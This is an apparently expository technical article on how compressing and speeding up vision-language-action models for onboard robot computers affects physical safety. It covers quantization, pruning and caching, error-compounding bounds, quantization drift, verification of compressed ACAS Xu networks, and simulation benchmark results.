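# Safety effects of compressing and speeding up the AI models that control robots

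## Robot control models and how they are made smaller and faster

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Developers build most VLAs on the same kind of large language model that runs chatbots, so VLAs are usually large, commonly with seven or eight billion parameters. A robot's onboard computer has limited capacity, so engineers often shrink the model, speed it up, or both before installing it. The effect on safety is unsettled. A robot running a shrunken model might collide more often, press too hard, misjudge a hazard, or fail in surroundings absent from the model's training data. A faster model might let the robot avoid a collision that would have happened while the slower original was still computing.

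Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Don't Run with Scissors* that OpenVLA, a freely available 7-billion-parameter VLA for robot arms, does not load on the Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA computer common on field robots. At the usual 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone need about 14 GB. The Orin NX has 8 or 16 GB of memory, which the operating system, the cameras and every other program on the robot also use. Jonna, Namgung and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit in *EdgeVLN* with StreamVLN, an 8-billion-parameter model that steers a robot through buildings from written directions. Its weights need 16.06 GB, nearly all of the board's 16.14 GB of memory.

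### What the models take in and put out

According to the model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's VLA for the robot's own computer takes text, images, and proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joints) as input and outputs only robot actions, as numbers. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a larger VLA as the company's most capable.

An embodied reasoning model reasons in words or images about space, objects and plans, and unlike a VLA, it may never issue a movement command itself. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe one that takes in live video, audio and text, plans a task in steps, and hands each step to whatever VLA the developer has connected. In their tests, it also stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and restarted it once the area was clear. So on some robots, one model recognises hazards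 and another controls movement, and an engineer can compress either.

*ActQuant* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) divides a VLA into four parts. A vision encoder turns each image into a list of vectors (visual tokens), a projector converts these into the language model's format, the language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head turns the result into movement. Compression usually targets the backbone (the vision encoder and language model) because it holds most of the parameters, while the projector and action head are compact and very sensitive to small changes.

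The action head can produce movements in three ways, which Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Physical AI*, set out in detail.

- OpenVLA outputs tokens. Its designers cut the range of each coordinate into bins, and the model emits bin numbers one after another as if they were words: three for displacement, three for rotation, one for the gripper.
- OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, uses direct regression and outputs all the numbers in one pass. This is quick but has a known weakness. If half the human demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a model trained to minimise squared error learns the average path, which goes through the cup. (OpenVLA-OFT minimises absolute error, which favours the median of each coordinate and can still combine coordinates into an invalid path.)
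- The $\pi_0$ model uses repeated denoising. It starts from random numbers $a$ and refines them over $N$ steps. At each step the action head computes a direction $v$, and the software updates $a \leftarrow a - v/N$. With ten steps the action head runs ten times, but the backbone only once.

### Why the model runs on the robot

A robot could send its camera images to a data centre and wait for movement commands to come back. Jonna and colleagues note that this adds network delay, requires a constant connection, and sends images of the robot's surroundings off the machine. Jabbour and colleagues point to mines, disaster zones and other planets, where the connection is unreliable or too slow for real-time control. On its product page for the on-device model, Google DeepMind also cites robots that have to operate without network latency or internet access.

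Carrying a data-centre processor on board isn't an option either, mainly because of power. One NVIDIA B200 draws around a kilowatt, by Jabbour and colleagues' figures, and a typical field robot's battery stores a few hundred watt-hours. A 300 watt-hour pack would run that chip for 18 minutes with nothing left for the motors. The Jetson boards that robots carry instead draw tens of watts. NVIDIA gives these figures for the Orin family, and NVIDIA lists the newer Thor alongside it:

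| Onboard computer | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 4–8 GB | 7–25 W |
| Jetson Orin NX | 8–16 GB | 10–40 W |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 32–64 GB | 15–60 W (industrial version to 75 W) |
| Jetson Thor | 128 GB | 40–130 W |

A 7-billion-parameter model fits easily on a Thor, so the reasons to compress it for that board are speed and energy. Much of the delay comes from reading weights from memory. The AGX Orin can read at most 204.8 GB per second, so one pass through 14 GB of weights takes at least 0.07 seconds, however fast the arithmetic is. A model that makes one pass for each of seven tokens therefore needs at least about half a second per movement. With 4-bit weights, that minimum would drop to roughly an eighth of a second if the hardware could use the 4-bit numbers directly, which it often can't, as discussed below.

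On the smallest boards, memory still limits which models can run. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents a lightweight program for running VLAs, tried seven models on an 8 GB Orin Nano. Five loaded, but versions N1.6 and N1.7 of GR00T, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, did not.

### Shrinking the weights

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Take four weights: 0.45, −0.17, 0.04 and −0.30. Four bits give sixteen possible codes, 0 to 15, so the quantizer places sixteen evenly spaced marks between the smallest weight and the largest. The range is 0.75, which makes the spacing, or scale, $s = 0.75/15 = 0.05$. The code that stands for zero, the zero point, is $z = 6$. Each weight takes the code $q$ of its nearest mark, and the computer later recovers an approximate value:

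$$\hat{w} = s\,(q - z)$$

The codes are 15, 3, 7 and 0, and the recovered weights are 0.45, −0.15, 0.05 and −0.30. Two are exact, and the other two are off by 0.02 and 0.01. The four weights now take up two bytes instead of eight, plus a little storage for $s$ and $z$, which a whole block of weights shares. Blocks have to be small because one large weight reduces the precision of all the others in its block. If the 0.45 were 1.20, the spacing between recoverable values would double and the 0.04 would round to zero.

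Most work on robots uses post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model without retraining it. The simplest method is round-to-nearest, described above. GPTQ and AWQ, two methods developed for language models, use a small calibration set of example inputs to choose roundings that change the model's outputs less. Some schemes also round the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs. W4A8, for example, means 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

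Models labeled "4-bit" vary a good deal. Akbari and colleagues quantize the entire backbone of OpenVLA-OFT to an average of 2.5 bits per weight, reducing it from 14.3 GB to 2.7 GB. Jonna and colleagues quantize only the feed-forward layers of StreamVLN's language model, 5.70 of 8.03 billion parameters. This reduces the size from 16.06 GB to 7.94 GB, and 16-bit numbers still take up more than half of the resulting "4-bit" file.

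Quantization always changes the model's outputs at least slightly, but whether it changes the model's speed depends on the software and the chip. Many programs expand 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication, and *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) gives this as the reason that memory savings on Jetson Orin boards do not necessarily reduce latency. *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (2026) reports storage and latency separately for the same reason. Two 4-bit versions of StreamVLN on the same board took 0.67 and 21 seconds per navigation step. Researchers also use "fake" quantization, which rounds the weights but keeps them in 16-bit form. This is a fair way to measure the effect on outputs, but it does not measure speed or memory use on the robot.

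Weight pruning removes weights that look unimportant. Jabbour and colleagues study the 2:4 pattern, which sets two of every four consecutive weights to zero because recent NVIDIA chips have circuits that skip zeros arranged this way. Magnitude pruning drops the smallest weights, so the four weights above become 0.45, 0, 0 and −0.30. A method called Wanda also considers how strong a signal usually reaches each weight. If the input to −0.17 were typically four times as strong as the others, Wanda would keep it and drop −0.30. Both methods cause much larger errors than rounding. Magnitude pruning shifts the second weight by 0.17, compared with 0.02 for 4-bit quantization. Pruning changes the model's outputs and, on a chip with the right circuits, its timing. In one of Jabbour and colleagues' tests, pruned OpenVLA completed none of its simulated tasks. Engineers can also prune larger pieces,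 such as channels, attention heads or whole layers, which needs no special circuits.

In distillation, engineers run a large "teacher" model on many inputs, record its outputs, and train a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. The student is a new network, so its outputs and timing both differ from the teacher's. The range of situations in the training data limits how closely it matches the teacher.

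### Doing less work per movement

The remaining methods leave the stored weights mostly alone and cut the computation.

Visual token pruning discards parts of the image. StreamVLN's vision encoder splits each frame into a 27 × 27 grid and pools it to 196 tokens. A robot with several cameras and a memory of past frames soon has far more visual tokens than words. Pruning methods score the tokens, often by how much attention the model gives them, and drop those with low scores. *ActPrune* (2026) prunes before the encoder runs, using the movements the model has just predicted. In a fixed camera's view, it keeps patches along the gripper's expected path and some that matter for the meaning of the scene. In the wrist camera's view, it drops patches that stay the same after correction for the camera's motion. This removes up to 59.5% of the arithmetic. Pruning changes both the model's outputs and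 its timing, and Gao and colleagues warn that such methods can omit contact cues or small objects. Another safety concern is that a rule that keeps whatever matters to the task may well drop a bystander's hand at the edge of the frame.

Caching reuses earlier results. In $\pi_0$, the encoded image does not depend on the half-finished movements, so the software can compute it once and reuse it at every denoising step, which changes the timing but not the output. VLA-Cache and similar methods reuse results from previous camera frames wherever the picture looks stable, an approximation that can alter the movements.

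Cutting the number of denoising steps needs no retraining. Going from ten steps to four saves six runs of the action head but gives a coarser result. One-Step Diffusion Policy uses distillation to train a generator that does in one step what its teacher did in a hundred.

Some models generate a subtask or a chain of reasoning in text before they output an action, and each word requires another pass through the backbone. Fast-ThinkAct shortens this step by distilling the written reasoning into a few compact internal vectors. Like cutting denoising steps, this changes both outputs and timing. It also removes text that an engineer or a monitoring program could have read.

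### Using each result for longer

A model that needs half a second per run can still drive a smooth arm if each run produces a sequence of movements, an action chunk. $\pi_0$ predicts 50 at a time. On a robot that makes 50 movements per second, it carries out 25 of them before it starts again from a new image. Chunking itself changes timing only, but it makes the robot act on old information. Gao and colleagues define the age of the observation behind the $j$-th movement of a chunk (counting from zero) as

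$$A_j = A_0 + j\,\Delta t$$

where $A_0$ is the age when the first movement starts and $\Delta t$ the time between movements. If the model takes 100 milliseconds and movements come every 20, the first uses an image 100 milliseconds old and the twenty-fifth an image 580 milliseconds old. Local controllers may keep correcting the joints throughout. A person who steps into view after the image was taken has no effect on the chunk unless some other system interrupts it.

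If the robot waits for each new chunk of movements, it pauses between chunks. Asynchronous inference removes the pause by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. By the time the new chunk is ready, however, the robot has moved on from the state that the chunk assumed, so switching straight to it can make the robot jerk. Real-time chunking, a widely used fix, freezes the movements that the robot will already have made by then and has the action head generate a continuation that fits them. Plain asynchronous inference changes timing, while real-time chunking also changes the model's outputs.

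### What can change, and how researchers test it

Success rate is the most common measure in this field, but it's a poor guide to physical safety. Jabbour and colleagues measured success and safety separately, recording collisions, joint-limit violations, unsafe object motion and breaches of containment. Uncompressed OpenVLA completed the task in 85.2% of attempts and committed at least one violation in 33.4%. These figures total 118.6%, so at least 18.6% of attempts both completed the task and broke a safety rule. A compression method could leave the success rate unchanged and still increase violations.

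A model's ability to recognise a dangerous situation or instruction is also separate from its skill at moving, as is its reliability under unfamiliar conditions. The model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 reports results competitive with larger models on familiar tasks but a limited ability to generalise to unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind recommends surrounding the VLA with other protections, including a reasoning model for hazards, low-level controllers for collisions and force, and hardware safety mechanisms. With these in place, an error in the compressed model doesn't necessarily have a physical effect.

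This research often uses two simulated test sets, LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus. In LIBERO, a robot arm does household-style tasks in four suites, which vary the spatial arrangement, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. LIBERO-Plus repeats such tasks with different cameras, lighting, layouts and other changes, so researchers usually use it to test how models handle unfamiliar conditions. Both count completed tasks. LIBERO does not record violations, so Jabbour and colleagues had to monitor for them themselves.

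These are closed-loop tests, in which the model's movements determine what the camera shows next. An open-loop test takes less work. It runs the compressed model on recorded images and measures how far its movements differ from the original's. *LoopQ* (2026) found that this error is a bad predictor of closed-loop success. Round-to-nearest, AWQ and GPTQ versions of the model $\pi_{0.5}$ differed about twentyfold in open-loop error but reached the same success rate, while a 4-bit ActQuant version with an error close to AWQ's lost 2.3 points on LIBERO-Plus.

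Compression could make a robot less safe by introducing errors that compound, or safer by letting it react sooner. A rounding error can move the gripper slightly off its usual path, so the next image is slightly unlike anything in the calibration set, and the model's error there is larger. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop in 2-bit models. Reaction time matters because a mobile robot has to stop within the free space ahead of it, and at one metre per second every half-second of delay uses up half a metre. Similarly, an arm has to correct a contact before the force passes a limit. Hansen and Xu call sub-second latency a requirement for operating robots safely.

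Both effects can occur in the same model. Gao and colleagues describe a trial in which OpenVLA's developers ran each version of the model 80 times on a real robot. The 16-bit model succeeded in 71.3% of attempts and the 4-bit model in 71.9%. The 8-bit model rounds more finely than the 4-bit model but succeeded in only 58.1%, which the developers attributed to its slower inference.

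## Theory of how compression errors grow when a robot acts on its own outputs

OpenVLA's developers attributed the 8-bit model's extra failures to slow inference. Compression can also make a model's outputs less accurate, and these errors are more dangerous in a robot than in a chatbot built on the same compressed language model. Suppose rounding lowers the probability of a chatbot's next word from 0.80 to 0.78. Software that always picks the most likely word still picks that one, so the next step starts from the same text as it would with the original model. But if rounding moves a robot's gripper one millimetre too far left, the next step starts from the wrong position.

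Rounding sometimes changes a word in a chatbot's output, and the chatbot then continues from that mistake. Yanlong Chen and colleagues argue in *Quantizing in the Loop* that this rarely does much harm, because the text still resembles the text engineers used to calibrate the model. But when rounding slightly changes a robot's actions, the robot soon encounters situations that its calibration set did not contain.

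### From a small error rate to a large cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can add up in imitation learning, where a model learns by copying an expert's demonstrations. Their result also applies to compression if we treat the original model as the expert and the compressed model as the learner.

A task lasts $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The cost can stand for anything, so for safety it could be 1 whenever the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, measured in states that the expert visits. Until its first error, the copy stays in those states. After an error at step $t$ it may be somewhere it has never been, and in the worst case all $T-t+1$ steps from then on cost 1. If errors are equally likely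 at every step, the expected extra cost is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

But $\varepsilon$ is only an average over the task. The errors might all fall on the first step, where each one spoils the whole run. The total probability of error is $\varepsilon T$ and each error can cost $T$, so with $J$ for total expected cost the general bound is

$$J(\text{copy})\le J(\text{expert})+\varepsilon T^2$$

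For a task of 520 steps (26 seconds at 20 movements per second) and a compressed copy that errs once in 10,000 steps, the bound is $0.0001\times 520^2\approx 27$ bad steps per run, or about 13.5 if the errors are spread evenly. About 95 runs in 100 contain no error, but in the other five, nearly every step could be bad. A test of 20 runs would therefore contain no errors about a third of the time.

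Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that quadratic growth does occur in some problems. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, their formula gives about 13 mistakes when the model must predict from its own previous outputs.

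The outlook improves if training covers the states that the copy itself reaches, so that $\varepsilon$ measures its error rate there. Imagine that the copy controls the robot for the first $t$ steps and the expert then takes over. Letting the copy keep control for one more step changes the total cost only if the two would choose different actions at that step. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost when the expert handles everything afterwards. Adding up over all the steps gives

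$$J(\text{copy})\le J(\text{expert})+u\,\varepsilon T$$

With $u=1$, the bound for the same task falls from 27 to about 0.05. If the expert needs ten steps to recover from a mistake, so that $u=10$, the bound is about 0.5. If the wrong action knocks a glass off the table, no later action can undo it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to 27. Training on the copy's own states therefore helps with mistakes that an expert could correct, but guarantees much less about irreversible ones, which include most of the accidents that matter for safety.

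Ross and colleagues proposed the DAgger algorithm to collect this training data. It runs the current copy, has the expert choose the right action in every state the copy reached, adds these examples to the data and retrains. This is expensive when the expert is a human, but for a compressed VLA, the original model can choose the actions.

The effect of an error also depends on when it happens. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) describes adding the same offset to a robot's movement at different steps of a task. One run recovered and another failed. Changing only the direction of the offset also changed the outcome. These are single illustrative runs, so they don't establish how often each outcome occurs, but they show why an average error is a poor guide to risk.

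### Continuous movements

The bounds above count a step as wrong if the copy's action differs from the expert's at all. This suits OpenVLA because it chooses actions from bins, and a small rounding error often leaves the choice unchanged. But a model such as $\pi_0$ outputs continuous numbers, and quantization slightly changes almost all of them, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful.

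*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors in this case can grow faster than quadratically, even in stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, and with experts that act smoothly and without randomness. On some such tasks, any equally smooth, deterministic copy that learns only from demonstrations makes errors in use that exceed its errors on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations are not enough to distinguish, and the right corrections for one destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not copy the expert faithfully. In the paper's simulation of such a system, sending zero commands, or even random ones, eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy.

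Some features of current VLAs help limit error growth. In the same simulation, a policy that generates movements by denoising did better than plain regression, and carrying out movements in chunks of four or eight did better still. Longer chunks, however, slow the robot's reactions, as described earlier. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation avoids the blow-up if the expert's demonstrated trajectories are spread widely enough.

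The theorem shows that a small error on recorded data can't rule out exponential divergence. This doesn't establish that compressed VLAs diverge that way, because the copies in the theorem learn only from demonstrations, whereas a quantizer starts from the original model's weights.

Akbari and colleagues looked for compounding errors in real quantized models. They ran two 2.5-bit versions of a VLA for 50 attempts each on LIBERO-Goal and computed what the 16-bit original would have done at every state each version reached. Both early and late in the attempts, the round-to-nearest version's actions differed from the original's by only 12 to 13% more than the ActQuant version's did. Yet the round-to-nearest version completed 6 attempts, while the ActQuant version completed 38.

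### Where a quantizer puts its errors

Chen and colleagues explain why standard quantizers are prone to this at very low precision and propose a remedy called LoopQ. In the same month, November 2026, Bukhari and colleagues gave the same name to a benchmark, which is the source of the open-loop comparison described earlier. From here on, the two are called "Chen et al.'s method" and "Bukhari et al.'s benchmark".

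Quantizers such as GPTQ handle one layer at a time. For a layer with weights $W$, they look for rounded weights $\hat W$ that minimise

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left((\hat W-W)\,H\,(\hat W-W)^{\top}\right),\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\!\left[xx^{\top}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, and the average runs over the calibration set, usually frames from human demonstrations. The expression is the average squared error in the layer's output. If a weight's input is almost always near zero in the demonstrations, the quantizer can round that weight very coarsely and barely increase this average.

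Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of two weights, $y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_2$ is near zero in the demonstrations. Say $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0.01$ there, and compare two ways of rounding:

| | Error in $w_1$ | Error in $w_2$ | Output error in demonstrations ($x_2=0.01$) | Output error after drift ($x_2=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding A | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| Rounding B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.075 |

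The quantizer selects A, whose error on the demonstrations is about a quarter of B's. The robot then moves slightly differently from the demonstrator and reaches a state where $x_2$ is 0.5. There, A's error is nine times the value measured during calibration and larger than B's. This error contributes to the self-reinforcing loop described earlier, which Chen and colleagues call quantization drift.

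They also give an inequality that suggests when to expect it. If $H'$ describes the inputs the layer meets in use, and $\Delta W=\hat W-W$, then

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W H'\Delta W^{\top})\le \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W H\,\Delta W^{\top})+\lVert H'-H\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2$$

The last term multiplies the change in the inputs by the size of the weight errors. Entering unfamiliar states therefore does little harm at high precision, where the weight errors are small, but more at 2 bits, where they are large.

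The team divided the change in inputs by source: altered lighting and colour, altered geometry such as camera position, and states that the 2-bit model's own movements had led to. Those states accounted for 45% of the change in the language model, 51% in the vision encoder, 48 to 57% in the action head's attention layers, and up to 83% in its other layers. In one simulated episode, for example, the full-precision GR00T N1.7 opened the middle drawer of a cabinet after 19 runs of the model. A 2-bit version with the same starting position and random noise reached for the upper drawer and stalled, and the middle drawer was still closed after 38 runs.

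Drift isn't the only fault they found. In $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, the action head learns about the scene only through attention. It compares its own queries $q$ with keys $K$ from the backbone and takes a weighted average of the backbone's values $V$:

$$o=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(qK^{\top}/\sqrt d\right)V$$

The result $o$ is the readout. Chen and colleagues compared the readouts of the full-precision and 2-bit versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ on identical images from one episode, so drift could not affect the comparison. The 2-bit readout was off by nearly the same amount in the same direction in all 19 runs of the model. They call this readout corruption. Random errors would partly cancel over an episode, but a constant error may push every movement the same way. Layer-by-layer rounding cannot prevent this because it does not take the readout into account. Akbari and colleagues found a related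 weakness in the usual objectives. When they chose precision by its effect on movements and ignored the magnitude of the weights, success rose from 57.7% to 88.4% at the same model size.

Chen et al.'s method has a step for each fault. The first, closed-loop calibration, quantizes the model as usual, runs the 2-bit result in simulation 256 times, and takes one state from each run. It adds these states to the demonstrations, along with copies of the demonstration frames with altered lighting and cropped edges, and quantizes the original model again. This resembles DAgger but needs no expert answers or retraining. A second round did no better than the first (56.7% success against 57.5%), although in principle the process should repeat because the new 2-bit model visits new states. The second step adjusts a small lookup table and scaling factors in each layer until the readouts match the original's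 more closely.

They tested both steps on 1,000 LIBERO-Plus tasks, half with a moved camera and half with a changed starting position for the robot. QTIP was the best existing 2-bit quantizer in their comparison. The figures are success rates in per cent, with all linear layers at 2 bits in the compressed versions:

| Model | Full precision | QTIP | Closed-loop calibration only | Chen et al.'s full method |
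|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 61.8 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 76.5 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 74.9 |

The full method recovers most of the loss, and on a physical arm it came within one success of full precision in 75 attempts. The evidence that drift caused the loss is weaker. Closed-loop calibration alone gained 1.6 and 0.8 points, and chance could account for much of that. Success fell from 55.9% to 54.8% when only the 2-bit model's own states were added to GR00T's calibration, without the altered lighting and cropping. With those states, the model coped better with a moved camera but worse with a changed starting position. If those states were the main source of the loss, calibrating on them should have helped more.

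The evidence for drift is stronger at 1 bit per weight, where closed-loop calibration raised $\pi_{0.5}$ from 39.9% to 45.0% on LIBERO-Plus and the second step raised it to 49.8%. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the 2-bit QTIP model succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 96.4% at full precision. So a good 2-bit quantizer showed no compounding in familiar conditions, and damage appeared only when conditions changed or precision fell further. Cruder quantizers did worse. A 2-bit GPTQ model completed 89.6% of the spatial tasks but only 45.6% of the long ones, as compounding would predict. But it also completed only 47.6% of the tasks in the Goal suite, so task length can't fully explain the failures.

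### From errors in movement to errors in position

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DA-PTQ*, describe the same accumulation in terms of the arm's geometry. Their term is kinematic drift, meaning the distance between the path the robot follows and the path it would have followed without quantization. If $\epsilon_t$ is the error in the movement command at step $t$, the gripper's deviation after $T$ steps is

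$$E_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}J^{(t)}\epsilon_t$$

The Jacobian matrix $J^{(t)}$ gives the distance the gripper moves for a small change in each command. On an arm that measures 0.8 metres from shoulder to fingertip, an error of 0.001 radians at the shoulder shifts the fingertip by 0.8 millimetres. The same error at a wrist joint 0.1 metres from the fingertip shifts it by 0.1 millimetres. Over 100 steps, shoulder errors in random directions would add up to roughly 8 millimetres, while errors always in the same direction would add up to 80 millimetres. A constant bias like the one Chen and colleagues found in the readout is therefore more worrying than noise of the same size.

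The sum leaves out the feedback that makes imitation errors compound. It treats each $\epsilon_t$ as given, but in a closed loop $\epsilon_t$ depends on how far the robot has already strayed. The sum also leaves out corrections. For example, a model may steer right when its input shows the gripper too far left.

Xu and colleagues use the idea to decide which layers of the action head to keep at 16 bits. Their rough calculation treats the model's seven outputs, which cover displacement, rotation and the gripper, as seven joints in a chain, so each output's weight depends partly on its place in the list. They acknowledge that this simplified geometry may not hold where the robot touches objects. A second step corrects the average and spread of the signals passing from the backbone to the action head.

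They applied the method to CogACT, a VLA with a denoising action head, at W4A8 in the SimplerEnv simulator. On one robot, the success rate was 51.3% at full precision, 48.9% with their method, and 43.5% with QuantVLA, an earlier quantizer. On another robot, under varied conditions, success fell only slightly on the short task of picking up a can, from 89.6% to 87.5%, but dropped from 46.6% to 24.7% on opening a drawer and putting an apple in it. That pattern fits accumulating error, although a two-stage task also has more ways to go wrong. The experiments measured success, memory and speed but not how far the gripper strayed, so they support the account of drift only indirectly.

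### Proofs about compressed controllers

A bound describes the worst case in general, while a simulation samples particular cases. For some small controllers, such as the well-studied ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, researchers can prove what the compressed version will do for every input in a given range.

The original ACAS Xu is a table of more than 2 GB. For each of 120 million combinations of distance, angle, speed and other variables, it stores scores for five pieces of advice: carry on, turn weakly left, turn weakly right, turn strongly left, or turn strongly right. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the practical storage limit for older avionics at about 120 MB. They trained neural networks to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage about a thousandfold.

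A network can match the table's scores closely and still give different advice, because the best and second-best advice often have nearly equal scores. A network trained to minimise squared error gave the table's turn advice only 72 to 74% of the time. Penalising errors that could change the ranking raised this to 90 to 94%. The first fast version was still less safe than the table, with 185 near mid-air collisions per million simulated encounters compared with 147. A penalty in the table made the scores jump abruptly, which a smooth network reproduces badly, so the team removed it from the training data and applied it afterwards by formula. They also trained the networks on the advice the full system would give after its own adjustments to the scores. With these changes, the rate fell to 156 and then to 145. All three versions ran at the same speed, so the degree of compression did not by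 itself determine safety.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of 45 such networks. Each has 300 ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once the case for each unit is fixed, the network is linear and ordinary linear programming can analyse it, but 300 units allow $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property, and if there is none, the property holds. It begins with a linear problem in which units may temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

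Reluplex proved, for 42 networks, that an aircraft directly ahead never leads to the advice to carry on. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the search ran out of time on four more. Reluplex disproved a third property after 11 hours by finding an input on which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table's. Katz and colleagues note that they can't fully guarantee the program's results because it uses rounded arithmetic itself.

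These proofs concern a single run of the network. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether the aircraft stay apart when the system issues new advice every second. They divided the possible collisions into small regions and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether any normal starting position leads there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings that the network receives, but not its weights. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder flying straight. Even so, they found encounters in which the original networks, without the rounding, let the aircraft collide. They could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Compression may not have caused these collisions, because the table was not shown to pass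 the same check. But the collisions do show that a controller can satisfy properties like those proved with Reluplex and still be unsafe.

A proof about a network may not hold after its weights are quantized. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that more bits do not always bring the quantized network's behaviour closer to the original's. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, to 1/4 with two, and to 3/8 with three. If a decision changes at 0.3, the one-digit and three-digit versions agree with the original, but the two-digit version doesn't. A network can therefore be robust at one precision and vulnerable at both a higher and a lower one. On an 890-unit network that recognises handwritten digits, the verification tool Reluplex gave wrong results for the quantized versions, more often at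 fewer bits.

Their own method encodes the chip's exact integer arithmetic. They used it to search 6- to 10-bit versions of that network for attacks, which are barely visible changes to an image that make the network misread the digit. It found every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes, while a more standard encoding timed out on everything above 6 bits. Lower precision makes such proofs easier. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), removing one bit from every number roughly halves the solver's running time. The report reduces that time further by computing the range of each number and giving it only the bits it needs.

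Halving the verification time does little to make verifying a VLA practical. OpenVLA has roughly half a million times as many parameters as one of the ACAS Xu networks. Deciding even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the known methods take exponentially longer as the network grows. Reluplex also requires functions that split into a few linear pieces, but a VLA's attention layers multiply signals together and apply functions that do not split this way. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, an older design for processing images, but not to attention layers.

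Even with faster solvers, it would still be hard to state what to prove. ACAS Xu receives distances and angles, so a short list of inequalities can express "an aircraft is directly ahead". A VLA with one small 224 × 224 colour camera receives 150,528 numbers, and no one has a formula for which images contain a human hand. A closed-loop proof in the style of Bak and Tran would also need equations for how the camera image changes as the arm moves and for what happens when the gripper touches something. Because a proof for one precision may not hold at another, engineers would have to repeat it for each quantized version they install.

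## Simulation tests that count completed tasks

No one can yet prove much about a whole VLA, so researchers mostly test it by running it. They run the original and compressed models on the same simulated tasks and count how many each completes. These tests are cheap and closed-loop, and they reveal a badly broken model within a few dozen attempts. A slightly damaged model is much harder to detect, and at least one published claim is based on a difference of three attempts in 200.

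### Four models under the same rounding

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, applied one round-to-nearest quantizer to four VLAs and ran 94,574 simulated episodes. Three of the models are OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$. The fourth, X-VLA, joins a vision-language model called Florence-2 to a denoising action head. On LIBERO, each version made 200 attempts per suite (190 for X-VLA). The quantizer used no calibration data and rounded nearly every linear layer, including those in the action head, which many robot-specific methods leave at 16 bits. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites:

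| Model | 16-bit original | W3 | W4 | W8 | W4A4 | W4A8 | W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.8 | 97.3 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 74.6 | 62.9 | 69.9 | 73.6 | 56.0 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 58.0 | 90.0 | 97.1 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 28.9 |
| X-VLA | 97.5 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 97.2 |

Eight-bit weights did not visibly reduce the performance of any of the four models. Results at 3 and 4 bits depended on the model, and the averages obscure some of the losses. For example, with 3-bit weights, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 78% of the spatial tasks but only 8% of the long ones.

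The zeros at W4A4 come from rounding the activations. The quantizer sets its scale by the largest activation in each token. If that value is 14, a 4-bit grid with integer levels from −7 to 7 has steps of 2, so every activation between −1 and 1 rounds to zero. An 8-bit grid over the same range of activations has steps of 0.11, so most of these small activations stay nonzero.

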